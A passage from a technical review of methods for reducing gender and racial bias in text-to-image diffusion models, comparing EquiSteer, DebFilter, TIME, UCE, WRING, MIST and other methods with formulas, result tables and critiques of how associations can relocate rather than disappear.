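The main test used eight professions, with 1,000 images for each neutral prompt. In a later experiment, Gaintseva and colleagues varied the gate's threshold and used 100 images per profession. The table shows the average distance from an even gender split in both experiments at the default threshold.

| Generator | Unedited, main test | EquiSteer, main test | EquiSteer, threshold experiment |
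|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.403 | 0.051 | 0.253 |
| SDXL | 0.381 | 0.075 | 0.120 |
| SANA | 0.473 | 0.097 | 0.153 |

In the main test, EquiSteer reduced even extreme gender imbalances. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the share of women among generated technicians from 0.7% to 37.5%, and the share of men among generated nurses from 0.7% to 43.2%.

The threshold experiment gives a much weaker result for the same generator, 25 points instead of 5. The smaller sample cannot explain this, since with 100 images per profession even a perfectly balanced generator would score only about four points by chance. Results for SDXL also vary. A third set of images, which the researchers used to check their classifier, gave 0.239, while correcting gender, race, age and body type together gave 0.012 for gender. EquiSteer improved the balance in all these runs, but the best figures may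 not be typical.

Human labels are another reason for caution. Two annotators sorted 50 images from SANA with EquiSteer, drawn evenly across the eight professions, and found women in only 24% of them, compared with 36% before the correction. A balanced generator would almost never produce a share as low as 24%.

The threshold experiment also shows that the gate can block useful corrections. Doubling the threshold on SDXL cut the gap from 0.120 to 0.060 and left explicit prompts almost unaffected. On SANA, raising it by half cut the gap to 0.070, but the share of correct images for prompts asking for a woman fell from 100% to 89.5%. Doubling it lowered that share to 59%. The best setting depends on the generator. Gaintseva and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for long prompts, where the gate blocks the correction more often.

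EquiSteer also reduced imbalances in race, age and body type, though body type improved least. After the correction, CLIP still labelled 97% of technicians in SDXL's images as having an average build. For race, the average gap on SDXL fell from 0.172 to 0.042 by CLIP's labels, but those labels are unreliable for race in these images. Of the people labelled white by GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, CLIP labelled only 26% as white, and GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators much more often than CLIP's did. With GPT-4o's labels, the gap in a separate set of images fell from 0.243 to 0.085.

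The gate turns the correction on or off for the whole image, and the injection pushes every position in the same direction. If a prompt describes a male doctor and a nurse of unspecified gender, the word "male" can switch off the correction for both. For prompts with two professions and no stated gender, EquiSteer reduced the gap by 83% on SDXL but only 48% on SANA.

### DebFilter: a fixed offset for some of the images

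In *DebFilter*, Lee and Kim (2026) apply a fixed correction to selected images. They use pairs of prompts, such as "a person who works as a doctor" and "a woman who works as a doctor", to work out how the value vector of "doctor" would have to change for the first prompt to produce the same cross-attention output as the second.

Let A_im be the attention weight that image position i gives to m, the token for "doctor", and let r_i be the part of the desired output at that position that the other tokens do not supply. The new value for "doctor" minimises

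Σ ‖A_im v − r_i‖²,

where the sum covers all image positions. The solution is

v = Σ A_im r_i / Σ A_im²,

so the positions that pay most attention to "doctor" count most. Unlike TIME, which discards the added word's vector, this calculation uses the complete output of the explicit prompt, so "doctor" can also take over what the word "woman" contributed.

Lee and Kim then find the token vector that comes closest to producing these new values in all layers. They subtract the original vector, average the differences over three occupations (CEO, firefighter and driver), and add this single offset to the vector of any profession. Offsets from different occupations pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.7 and 0.85. This supports the idea behind Chuang and colleagues' single matrix, that a large part of the difference between "male" and "female" is the same for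 many professions.

The offset often switches the gender of the person shown, so balance comes from applying it to only some of the images. In the surgeon example, unedited Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced men in 107 of 120 images. Setting the offset to apply to half of the images changed 43 of those men to women, leaving 64 men and 56 women. Subtracting the offset is supposed to change women to men.

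On SDXL, the more common gender's average share fell from 83.25% to 62.10%, so the distance from an even split fell from 33 percentage points to 12. Lee and Kim took the 83.25% figure for the unedited model from an earlier paper. In their full list of results for Stable Diffusion 2.1, correction worked much better towards women than towards men. The average gap on the 2d scale fell from 0.78 to 0.19 for 54 professions they corrected towards women, but only from 0.51 to 0.38 for 30 they corrected towards men, and it grew for 12 of those 30. The gap did not change for housekeepers and barely changed for receptionists and secretaries. The paper's main table gives better results than the full list for dentists, translators and civil servants.

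The fixed proportion causes some of the failures. If a profession is already balanced and the method turns half of its images towards men, about a quarter of the images will show women, which is a gap of 0.5. The gap for auditors rose from 0.03 to 0.50 in this way. To avoid this, users of the method have to generate images first and then choose a proportion for each profession. EquiSteer avoids it by pushing in both directions with equal probability.

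DebFilter has an advantage in scenes with several people because it changes individual tokens. For "a doctor and a nurse", Lee and Kim added the offset to "doctor" and subtracted it from "nurse". In their examples, both genders reversed and the layout stayed the same. This works only if the generator connects each word with the right person.

### Corrections that respond to the unfinished image

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) presents a method that revises the prompt embedding during generation. The method assigns each image a target attribute. At each step in part of the denoising process, it estimates the finished image and uses CLIP to compare the estimate with texts such as "a male person" and "a female person". It then adjusts the embedding by gradient descent, with one loss that moves the image toward the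 target attribute and another that keeps it close to the original prompt.

Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed change to the embedding cannot adapt to what appears in the image. On their measure of gender imbalance, where lower is better, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 0.82 without correction, 0.81 with a single early adjustment, 0.29 with repeated adjustments and 0.25 with both. However, the single adjustment was one step of their own method and left the images very similar to the originals. Its score is weak evidence against fixed edits in general, because DebFilter's offset stays the same at every step and still changes many images from one gender to the other.

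Vardhana balances a whole batch instead of giving each image a target. The method first generates 2,000 images for a prompt and groups them by visual similarity. It then adjusts the denoiser's internal features while making new images, so that the batch spreads more evenly over the groups. In one set of faces, this raised the share of men from 22% to 44%. The method can also balance differences that have no name, such as whether pictures of "a peaceful moment" contain people. It doesn't suit requests for a single picture, because spreading one image over all the groups would favour an ambiguous picture.

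### What one-off edits still offer

Defenders of TIME and UCE can reply that the edited model is the same size and speed as the original, and that anyone who copies the weights also gets the correction. CO-ALIGN has the same advantages after its three hours of training. EquiSteer adds calculations to every cross-attention layer at every step, and Kim and colleagues' method has to decode and score unfinished pictures as well. Both also depend on extra software that a user of an openly released model can leave out.

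One-off edits also need no attribute sampler, a component that assigns each image to a category from a fixed list. Someone willing to use a sampler could write the chosen word into the prompt. When Orgad and colleagues did this, the average distance from an even split was 7 percentage points. EquiSteer's main results range from 5 to 10 points on other generators and professions, so random assignment alone may account for most of its success. Adding a word requires no access to the model's internals, but it still requires a way to recognise explicit prompts.

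Critics are right that a fixed edit applies to neutral and explicit prompts alike, but the damage can be limited. TIME has no gate to turn its edits off for explicit prompts, yet those prompts mostly kept working after the edits.

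## Do the edits remove an association or move it?

When the gender gap for "doctor" shrinks, the generator may have stopped linking doctors with men, or the link may have changed form. *Relocation* is the outcome in which an association weakens where an edit targeted it and persists or grows somewhere else. Critics of the edits make three separate claims of this kind:

- The corrected embedding still contains the association, and a classifier can recover it.
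- Removing one concept from an embedding strengthens its links to other concepts.
- The images show the association again through a different attribute, such as a person's surroundings or posture.

The evidence for each is different, and an edit can fail one of these tests and pass the others.

### Recovering gender from corrected vectors

The best-known evidence of recovery comes from word embeddings, in which every word has one fixed vector. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, which Chuang and colleagues later adapted for prompts. The method projects a gender direction, roughly "he" minus "she", out of the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition. Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

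Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most strongly associated with men before the correction and the 500 most strongly associated with women. A clustering algorithm divided the corrected vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original associations of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% after the correction and 98.3% before it. A classifier still reached 96.5% on embeddings trained to collect gender information in a single coordinate, which users can then drop.

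The gender association survives because most words stay close to the same words as before. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but remains near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". For professions, the correlation between the original gender association and the number of male-leaning neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that such corrections mostly hide the bias.

Their results show that the information remains, but some of it may not be about gender. The most extreme words included "petite" and "bra" on one side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the other. A classifier could separate clothing from sport even if the vectors contained no gender information, and removing that difference would remove part of the words' meaning. Zhao and colleagues describe the same trade-off for CLIP, where removing a limited number of directions can leave a signal that a linear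 classifier detects, while removing more can damage other content that overlaps with gender.

No one seems to have published an equivalent test for the prompt embeddings of an image generator, although it would be simple. Researchers could correct the embeddings of several hundred job titles, train a classifier on some of them to predict which gender the unedited generator usually draws for each title, and test it on the rest. The closest result is Zhao and colleagues' own test on CLIP embeddings of face photographs, where removing ten directions reduced a gender classifier's accuracy to near chance. But a photograph of a face shows gender directly, while the prompt "a doctor" only suggests it, so the result may not apply to prompts.

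The image-generation version of Chuang and colleagues' calibration matrix, C, makes the gender signal smaller but does not strictly remove it. C multiplies each direction by 1/(1 + λ′σ²), which is never zero, so C has an inverse. A linear classifier that reads gender from the original embedding z by computing a·z can therefore get exactly the same number from the corrected embedding Cz by using the weights C⁻¹a.

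Being able to recover an association from an edited embedding matters less than it seems to. The denoiser's key and value matrices stay fixed when the embedding is edited, so unlike a newly trained classifier, they cannot increase their weights to make up for the weaker signal. Recovery tests measure what a classifier could learn from an embedding, but the images depend on how the denoiser uses it. The clearest examples are TIME and UCE, which leave the prompt embedding untouched. A classifier could recover every association from it, yet both methods reduce the gap in the images more than the calibration matrix does.

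*Least Squares Concept Erasure* (LEACE), a formula for removing an attribute from a set of vectors, can in principle give a stronger guarantee. It makes the groups' average vectors equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, and when the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the group. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) applies the idea to speech recognition. Bolukbasi and colleagues' method does not make the averages equal for male-leaning and female-leaning words. If it did, two simple clusters could not have matched the lean so well. But even LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers, and a denoiser is highly nonlinear.

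Projection can also remove information that users need. *SANER* (2024), which proposes a different way of correcting CLIP, tests Stable Diffusion with a text encoder corrected by projection. With this encoder, the generator matched the gender stated in prompts much less often and produced men for "A photo of a female doctor". An edit can thus weaken the effect of a stated gender while the default for "doctor" stays male.

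### How projection can strengthen other concepts

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, argue that projecting one concept out of a CLIP embedding amplifies biases that nobody was checking. Walter Gerych also led the work on *BendVLM*. They define bias as a difference between two cosine similarities:

bias(v, d₁, d₂) = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂).

If v is the embedding of "a loyal dog", d₁ stands for Labradors and d₂ for pit bulls, a positive value means that the phrase is closer to Labradors. Suppose someone now projects the background of the photo (indoors or outdoors) out of v. Let Pv be the part that this removes. If d₁ and d₂ have length 1, the breed bias becomes

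(|v| / |v − Pv|) · bias(v, d₁, d₂) + (d₂·Pv − d₁·Pv) / |v − Pv|.

The factor at the front comes from the length of the vector. Cosine similarity divides by length, and removing part of a vector makes it shorter, so the same breed component is divided by a smaller number. If v has length 1 and the removed component is 0.6, the remaining length is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. The factor is then 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a breed bias of 0.20 grows to 0.25.

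The fraction on the right is the *altering term*. It is zero when the breed directions are perpendicular to the background directions. If they overlap, it can be positive or negative. Suppose the Labrador direction has an inner product of 0.2 with the removed background direction and the pit bull direction has none. Then d₁·Pv is 0.12, the altering term is −0.12/0.8 = −0.15, and the bias falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If the pit bull direction has that overlap instead, the bias rises to 0.40.

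In the perpendicular case, amplification is certain whenever the projection removes anything, but its size varies a lot:

| Removed component of a unit vector | Remaining length | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 1.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.67 |

Removing a faint gender signal would hardly change anything else, but the size of the removed component depends on how the concept is represented. If the method projects out complete prompt embeddings, it also removes the content they share, so the vector can shrink much more than it would from losing its gender content alone.

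### Rotating instead of removing

WRING, short for Weighted Rotational Debiasing, avoids the loss of length by putting something neutral in place of the removed part:

v′ = v − Pv + |Pv| w.

Here w is a vector of length 1 that lies within the removed concept's subspace and is equally similar to every attribute, such as "indoors" and "outdoors". To find it, let the columns of A be the attribute vectors. Since w must be a combination of these columns, w = Aα for some α, and equal similarity means that AᵀAα is proportional to a vector of ones. Solving for α and rescaling gives

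w = A(AᵀA)⁻¹1 / |A(AᵀA)⁻¹1|.

When the two attribute vectors have the same length, w points halfway between them. The corrected vector has the same length as the original, so the factor of 1.25 disappears and a perpendicular breed bias of 0.20 stays at 0.20. WRING still changes the bias when concepts overlap. Gerych and colleagues say the contribution from w dampens that change, but algebraically it can also increase the change, depending on how the concepts overlap.

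Unlike the calibration matrix, WRING cannot be merged into the key and value matrices. The length |Pv| is not a linear function of v, so no single matrix can perform the correction for all prompts.

Gerych and colleagues tested WRING with three CLIP models. They used FairFace and CelebA photographs of people to study gender and race, Spawrious dog images to study breed and background, and a set of fashion images to study season, colour and gender. In each test, they corrected one concept in a search query and measured how the balance of another changed among the top results. The queries about people concerned appearance, behaviour and media portrayal, and those about dogs concerned traits such as being dangerous or friendly. The concepts were almost perpendicular in the first three datasets, with average similarities of at most 0.026, compared with 0.23 in the fashion data.

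Projection and WRING both reduced the bias they targeted on FairFace, CelebA and Spawrious, but projection changed the uncorrected concept much more. The same pattern appeared when WRING replaced projection inside *BendVLM*'s method. For the fashion data, Gerych and colleagues show the ten best matches for "expensive", which were less skewed towards one colour after WRING.

These results support the claim that projection changes bias, but not the stronger claim that it amplifies bias. The score is the absolute change in bias as a percentage of the original, so a reduction counts the same as an increase. Gerych and colleagues say that projection does not always increase bias and that its effect is unpredictable.

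The length factor also cannot explain changes in search results. A search compares every image with the same query, so changing the query's length multiplies all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change their order. The order changes because the removed concept no longer contributes to the scores. If gender and race both influenced which photographs matched "a criminal" and a correction removes gender, race accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences. This is a real form of relocation, but the length factor doesn't cause it.

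The results for classification are mixed too. Gerych and colleagues corrected CLIP for gender in a hair colour task on CelebA and measured accuracy for the worst-performing group, with groups defined first by gender and then by three other attributes.

| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 72.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Projection | 78.9% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
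| WRING | 80.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

WRING helped more than projection with gender and did slightly less harm for age and nose shape. It did more harm for skin tone, where the difference in accuracy between groups grew from 5.3 to 8.9 points with WRING and to 6.4 with projection.

### Does the amplification reach an image generator?

In the standard cross-attention design, the argument about length mostly does not apply. The denoiser computes keys and values as W_K v and W_V v, and neither product divides by the length of v. If d is perpendicular to everything the projection removes, then

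d·(v − Pv) = d·v.

In the example, the projection leaves the breed component at 0.20. The component rises to 0.25 only if the shortened vector is rescaled to length 1. Without rescaling, the denoiser receives the same breed component as before.

Cross-attention does contain a different kind of normalisation, because the softmax makes the weights of all tokens sum to 1. In the earlier example, an edit that lowered the score for "CEO" from 3 to 2 would raise the weight of "photo" from 0.11 to 0.24. This shifts influence between the words of the prompt, but it does not strengthen one concept inside the vector for "CEO" relative to another.

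Some pipelines do rescale vectors. In the earlier example, the correction by Lian and colleagues turned (0.6, 0.8) into (0.24, 0.97), keeping the length at about 1. A generator that received this vector would get a 21% stronger signal for everything except gender, including the profession, so the other concepts would keep their proportions to each other. EquiSteer also restores the original length of each cross-attention output, but only after adding a new attribute signal. If the added signal is as long as the removed one, the rest of the output does not change. If the removed part has length 0.6 and the added part only 0.3, the rest grows by 17%.

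Newer transformer-based generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 also normalise text vectors inside their attention blocks, so the factor could return there. *FairImagen* projects embeddings in such a pipeline and would be a good test case. Gerych and colleagues tested only search and classification, so it is still unknown whether the effect is large enough to change images.

TIME and UCE can also strengthen an association in another concept, but through spillover between similar words. Edits unrelated to people can have demographic side effects too. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for removing concepts from image generators, tested whether such removals change the gender and ethnic balance of the images. ESD, a method that retrains the denoiser, consistently made both more skewed. The results for UCE showed no consistent direction.

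### Balancing one attribute can skew another

Gandikota and colleagues noticed that an image generator can link attributes to each other as well as to professions. In their tests, 48 of 100 images for "a black person" showed men, compared with 96 of 100 for "a native american person". They report these counts as properties of the prompts and do not say that UCE caused them. The counts matter because UCE balances race by adding the vectors of such words to a profession.

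If a race correction made half the people in a set of images black and the other half Native American, and each group kept the gender split of its own prompt, the set would be (48 + 96)/2 = 72% male. The correction would meet its race target but put the share of men 22 percentage points above an even split. Words that describe neither race nor gender can also shift the gender split, as in the earlier example of "successful person", which mostly produced men.

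Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate One, Skew Another?*, measured how often this happens. They corrected eight attributes, including gender, ethnicity, age, clothing, emotion and body type, one at a time for 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. In over 29% of cases, correcting one attribute made another less balanced. They used ITI-GEN, which learns extra prompt tokens from reference photographs, so the figure does not apply directly to projection or closed-form edits. But any method that adds an attribute by using the model's own representation of it has the same problem.

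Their tool for predicting these effects works much like the calculation above. It generates images for every explicit version of a prompt, such as "a male musician" and "a female musician", combines them in equal numbers, and checks whether another attribute has moved closer to its target. Scores range from −1, the largest possible deterioration, to 1, the largest possible improvement. Making athletes ethnically diverse scored −0.40 for gender balance because the South Asian athletes were mostly men. Some effects were positive. Varying librarians' clothing in Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.31 for emotion because the generator drew librarians in informal clothes as happier. The predictions correlated at 0.65 with the effects of real corrections, so the tool can help choose what to check, but the checks are still needed.

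### Editing combinations through the end token

*MIST* responds to Gandikota and colleagues' finding by balancing combinations of race and gender, such as "an Asian female lawyer", rather than each attribute separately. It makes the correction through the end token, the only token that comes after the whole prompt and can therefore summarise it. In the paper's examples, replacing the end token of "a woman" with that of "a woman with lipstick" added lipstick and left the rest of the face nearly unchanged.

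The method compares the end token of a neutral prompt with those of explicit versions. Let Δ_k be the difference between the neutral prompt and version k. The new key or value matrix W′ minimises

Σ ‖W′Δ_k‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²,

where W is the original matrix. *MIST* reaches the new matrix by gradual training, and stops when CLIP finds the desired balance in 200 images. But the objective also has an exact solution:

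W′ = W(I + (1/λ) Σ Δ_kΔ_kᵀ)⁻¹.

The matrix on the right has the same form as Chuang and colleagues' calibration matrix. *MIST* differs mainly in which vectors it compares and when it stops. Like the calibration matrix, it should weaken the effect of explicit prompts such as "a female lawyer", which *MIST*'s main tests do not include.

*MIST* reports good results for gender. Across nine professions, the average gap on the 2d scale was 0.86 in the unedited generator, 0.28 with UCE and 0.14 with *MIST*. However, the individual figures for UCE and TIME match those Gandikota and colleagues had already published, so the comparison may combine results from different experimental set-ups. For combinations of attributes, *MIST* reports roughly equal shares in most cases, based on 500 images labelled by CLIP, but warns that those labels are unreliable for race.

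*MIST* also tested nine professions that the edit was not supposed to change. Its edit altered the pixels of the images less than UCE did for eight of them, including teachers and CEOs. This is reassuring about spillover in general, but pixel change does not measure whether the gender balance shifted.

Balancing combinations of listed attributes keeps an association from moving between those attributes, but it can still move to an unlisted one. Each attribute added to the list multiplies the number of combinations. Two genders and the six racial categories that *MIST* uses give 12, adding two age groups gives 24, and adding glasses gives 48. Glasses are a realistic example because 88% of the images for "an image of a CEO" in *MIST*'s test showed men with glasses. Someone who corrected only gender might never notice if the women wore glasses less often than the men.

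### Houses that change with the owner's race

In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) show that an edit can remove a stereotype from the person in an image but bring it back in the background. They generated images for "face of successful man with his house" from the same starting noise, with and without corrections for race. The unedited generator mostly drew men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. UCE and another method, Interpret Diffusion, made the men more diverse, but some of the men from other racial groups now stood in front of poorer or more run-down buildings.

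A likely reason is that the generator associates words such as "Black" and "Indian" with more than appearance, so when UCE adds their vectors to the target for a concept, it adds those other associations too. The edit cannot restrict the change to the person, because every image position that attends to the edited word receives the new value.

Park and colleagues' alternative, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), draws a random attribute for each image and adds its influence mainly where there is a person. A small network predicts an extra attention score for the attribute at every image position. If S contains these scores and V_a the attribute's value vectors, the cross-attention output becomes

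softmax([QKᵀ/√m, S]) [V, V_a],

where the brackets place the added scores and values next to the original ones. Park and colleagues trained the network with outlines of people, and penalised it for giving the attribute any weight outside them. The outlines are not necessary once training is finished. The method also learns to add little when the image already shows the chosen attribute.

The comparison covers 36 professions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and pairs each corrected image with the unedited image generated from the same noise. In the table, an imbalance of 0 means an equal split between groups, and 1 means that every image shows the same group. Similarity measures how much of the original image's content remains, with a maximum of 1. "With setting" means that the prompt also described a background, such as a hospital or workshop.

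| Attribute and method | Imbalance, short prompt | Imbalance, with setting | Similarity, short prompt | Similarity, with setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, unedited | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Gender, UCE | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.757 | 0.747 |
| Gender, EFA | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.916 | 0.941 |
| Race, unedited | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Race, UCE | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.787 | 0.801 |
| Race, EFA | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.938 | 0.958 |

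UCE's correction was weaker when the prompt described a setting, while EFA's hardly changed. UCE also altered images of scenes without people. For almost 15,000 captions of such scenes, the FID between edited and unedited images (0 would mean identical statistics) was 11.65 after UCE's gender correction and 0.23 with EFA.

These figures show that UCE changes more than the person, but not that the changes follow a stereotype, because a different tree or wall lowers the similarity score just as a poorer house does. The evidence for stereotyped changes, the more serious problem, consists of selected examples. Park and colleagues did not count how often houses became poorer for each racial group. Such a count would be straightforward, since a vision-language model or human annotators could rate the houses without seeing their owners.

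### Balanced counts and overlapping attention

In *BiasMap*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfectly balanced images would not prove that a generator has separated gender from professions. They looked inside Stable Diffusion 1.5 as it generated 100 images for each of 20 professions. For every image, they made one map of the positions that responded most to the profession and another of those that responded most to gender or race. They can make the second map even if the prompt does not mention the attribute, by calculating how much attention its word would receive. The overlap score is the area the two maps share divided by the total area they cover.

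| Method | Gender gap | Gender overlap | Race gap | Race overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.59 | 0.363 | 0.82 | 0.414 |
| UCE | 0.25 | 0.352 | 0.35 | 0.411 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 | 0.32 | 0.438 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 | 0.38 | 0.250 |

UCE more than halved both gaps but left the overlap almost unchanged. Fair Diffusion, which steers each image towards a chosen attribute during generation, reduced the gaps further, but the overlap increased. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that "output-level parity does not imply latent fairness." Their own method adjusts the unfinished image at each step to push the two maps apart.

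The table shows that the two measures differ, but it is less clear that overlap measures bias. Each map marks the 30% of positions with the strongest response, so two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.18 by chance. The unedited generator's score is about twice that. But the prompts asked for "a photo of the face of" a professional, and a face shows both gender and much of who the person is, so even a perfectly fair generator would have to draw both in the same place.

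BiasMap's results also suggest that overlap has little to do with the default gender. BiasMap brought the gender overlap close to chance, but the gender gap fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. The race gap fell sharply, to 0.38. But when the researchers combined BiasMap with ITI-GEN, the race gap was 0.57, even though the overlap was lower still, at 0.229. Overlap therefore does not predict how often each group appears, though it may help explain why changing a person's gender also changes their uniform or tools.

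### How the generator portrays each gender

A generator can draw equal numbers of men and women and still portray them differently. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes most of the BiasMap researchers, studied such differences across 20 occupations and four generators: Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ. The team used prompts that stated the person's gender, such as "A realistic photograph of a woman working as" a given occupation, and generated the matching image of a man from the same noise.

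The researchers had a vision-language model describe each person's activity, gaze, expression, posture and clothing, along with the framing and any objects, without mentioning gender. They turned common phrases from these descriptions into a fixed list of features before comparing men with women, so that they wouldn't look only for differences they already expected. They also generated men and women without an occupation. They subtracted the differences between men and women in those images from the differences for, say, firefighters to find what the occupation added.

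All four generators more often showed men doing the work, while women were more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. The difference in activity appeared only when the prompt named an occupation. It tended to be larger in occupations where few women work, and this trend was statistically significant in three generators. Women looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of occupation and generator, and the average difference ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years. In three generators, the age difference grew with the occupation's pay.

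Chakraborty and colleagues tested unedited generators, so an edit did not cause these differences, but balancing the counts could make them more common. TIME takes its targets from prompts such as "a female CEO", and nothing in those targets would correct how the generator portrays the women it adds. If an edit raises the share of women among CEOs from 4% to 35%, and those women mostly pose while the men work, the numerical gap shrinks but the stereotype that men work and women pose appears in many more images. Nobody seems to have run this audit on a generator edited with TIME, UCE or a corrected embedding, so the size of the effect is unknown.

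Existing corrections did little to reduce the differences in how men and women were portrayed, or made them larger. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, BiasMap removed only 9% of the difference that came from the occupation. Fair Diffusion increased that difference to 129% of its original size, even when the researchers told it which features to correct. It reversed some of the features, so that men now posed more often than women. An overall score made this result look almost perfect because it let opposite differences cancel out.

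An image's layout takes shape in the first 10 to 20% of the generation steps, so the paper's own method, Early Attribute Marginalization, intervenes early. It follows the average of the noise predictions for "a man" and "a woman", then switches to the gender the user requested. This removed 58 to 72% of the difference that came from the occupation and kept the requested gender in at least 95% of images. The difference in age fell by only 29 to 40%, since facial details form later.

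On FLUX.1, they also tried averaging the two prompt embeddings instead of the two predictions, for the same number of steps. The layouts matched just as well, but only 84% of the images showed the requested gender, compared with 98.6% when they averaged the predictions. In one example, the averaged embedding turned a female chef into a man. A prompt embedding halfway between "man" and "woman" does not necessarily have a neutral effect on the denoiser.

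## What the unedited denoiser does with an edited prompt

Multiplying every token's vector c by a matrix P has the same effect on cross-attention as replacing every key and value matrix W with WP:

W(Pc) = (WP)c.

TIME and UCE are both edits of this kind, although their formulas do not show it at first sight. TIME takes its targets from the model's own response to another prompt, v_i* = Wc_i*. With that substitution, W moves to the front of the solution:

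W′ = W(λI + Σ c_i*c_iᵀ)(λI + Σ c_ic_iᵀ)⁻¹.

Everything after W depends only on text vectors and λ, so it is the same matrix P for keys and values in all 16 layers. Multiplying each prompt embedding by P and using the original weights therefore gives the same cross-attention as using the edited weights. UCE's solution factors in the same way, because its targets W(c + αa) and its preserved values Wp also start with W. Its repeated rounds just multiply several such matrices together. The exact solution of *MIST*'s objective also has this form.

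Weight edits could do much more than this, because the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have about 19 million entries in total, while P has about 590,000. But TIME and UCE don't use these extra degrees of freedom when they edit keys and values with the same settings in every layer.

The equivalence fails for weight edits that differ between layers or change only the value matrices, because no change to the embedding reproduces them. SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 also pass a single pooled vector for the whole prompt to other parts of the denoiser, and editing the cross-attention weights does not affect this vector.

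Classifier-free guidance is the most important exception for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppose an edit shifts the noise prediction for "a CEO" by δ. If only the prompt's embedding changes, a guidance scale of s moves the step by sδ. New weights also process the empty prompt, and if they shifted its prediction by δ as well, the step would move by only δ. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting, the embedding edit would then be 7.5 times as strong. If the new weights leave the empty prompt's prediction unchanged, the two edits are equally strong, so it makes sense to put the empty prompt on UCE's preserve list.

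### Encoder-only and denoiser-only methods

Mansi and colleagues sort earlier corrections by the component each one edits. They class Chuang and colleagues' matrix as a text-encoder method, and TIME and UCE as denoiser methods. They say text-encoder methods fail because the denoiser receives unfamiliar embeddings, and denoiser methods fail because the encoder's skew remains and works against the correction.

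For linear edits, the identity undermines both explanations. If Pc is unfamiliar input for W, then a model with the weights WP computes the same unfamiliar keys and values from an ordinary embedding. Although the original skew is still in c after a TIME edit, it reaches the denoiser only through WP, which contains the correction. The result depends on which P a method computes, not on where the method stores P. In their own comparison, methods from both groups produced more incoherent images than the unedited model, which fits this reading.

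The division does matter for other methods. CO-ALIGN also trains the query matrices, and DiffLens changes features in the middle of the denoiser. No linear edit of the embedding can reproduce either. Fine-tuning a text encoder also goes beyond a fixed P, since it can change the embeddings of "a doctor" and "a male doctor" in unrelated ways. A more useful division is therefore between methods that change only what cross-attention reads from the text and methods that change how the denoiser processes the image.

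### How a fixed edit changes proportions

A fixed edit contains no randomness, but it can raise the share of women among generated CEOs from 4% to 35% because the starting noise varies between images. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise for the prompt "a CEO" leads to either a man or a woman. The edit moves the boundary between these two sets of noises, so noises near the boundary that used to produce a man now produce a woman.

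*LightFair* (2025), which corrects Stable Diffusion by fine-tuning its text encoder, includes pairs of "CEO" pictures made from the same noise before and after fine-tuning. Some of the men become women, while the layout stays largely the same.

The number of images that switch depends on how many noises lie near the boundary. In the normal-distribution model used earlier to compare fixed and random pushes, a push of 0.5 towards women raises their share among lawyers from 29% to 48%. The same push raises it only from 4% to 11% among CEOs, and from 1.6% to 5% among construction workers. This may partly explain why Chuang and colleagues still got no women for "carpenter" and "builder". A correction can shift these professions as far as any other and still change very few images in a set of 100.

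By the same reasoning, an unedited model can already produce most of the missing pictures. If 4% of noises lead to a female CEO, a provider could keep drawing noises until one does, which takes 25 attempts on average. An even split of men and women would take about 13 generated images per image delivered, and about 32 for construction workers. Steering the noise would avoid most of that waste. *Rethinking Training for De-Biasing Text-to-Image Generation* (Eunji Kim and colleagues, 2025) looks for this kind of unused potential in Stable Diffusion. Mansi and colleagues group Kim's method with others that steer the text signal or the initial noise during generation and leave all weights unchanged. These methods leave the association in the model but change which of its possible outcomes users see.

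### Why the midpoint between two prompts is not a balance

In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) averaged the denoiser's responses to "a male nurse" and "a female nurse" and used the result for the gender part of a picture. This produced androgynous people instead of an even mix of men and women.

The reason lies in the *score*, the direction in which a small change makes a noisy image y more probable for a given prompt. Mathematically, it is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to y, and the denoiser's noise prediction gives the same information on a different scale. Suppose that a share π of the pictures for "a CEO" should show men, and write p_m and p_f for the probabilities of y under the male and female versions of the prompt. The correct score for the mixture is

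w·s_m + (1 − w)·s_f, with w = πp_m/(πp_m + (1 − π)p_f),

where s_m and s_f are the scores of the two versions.

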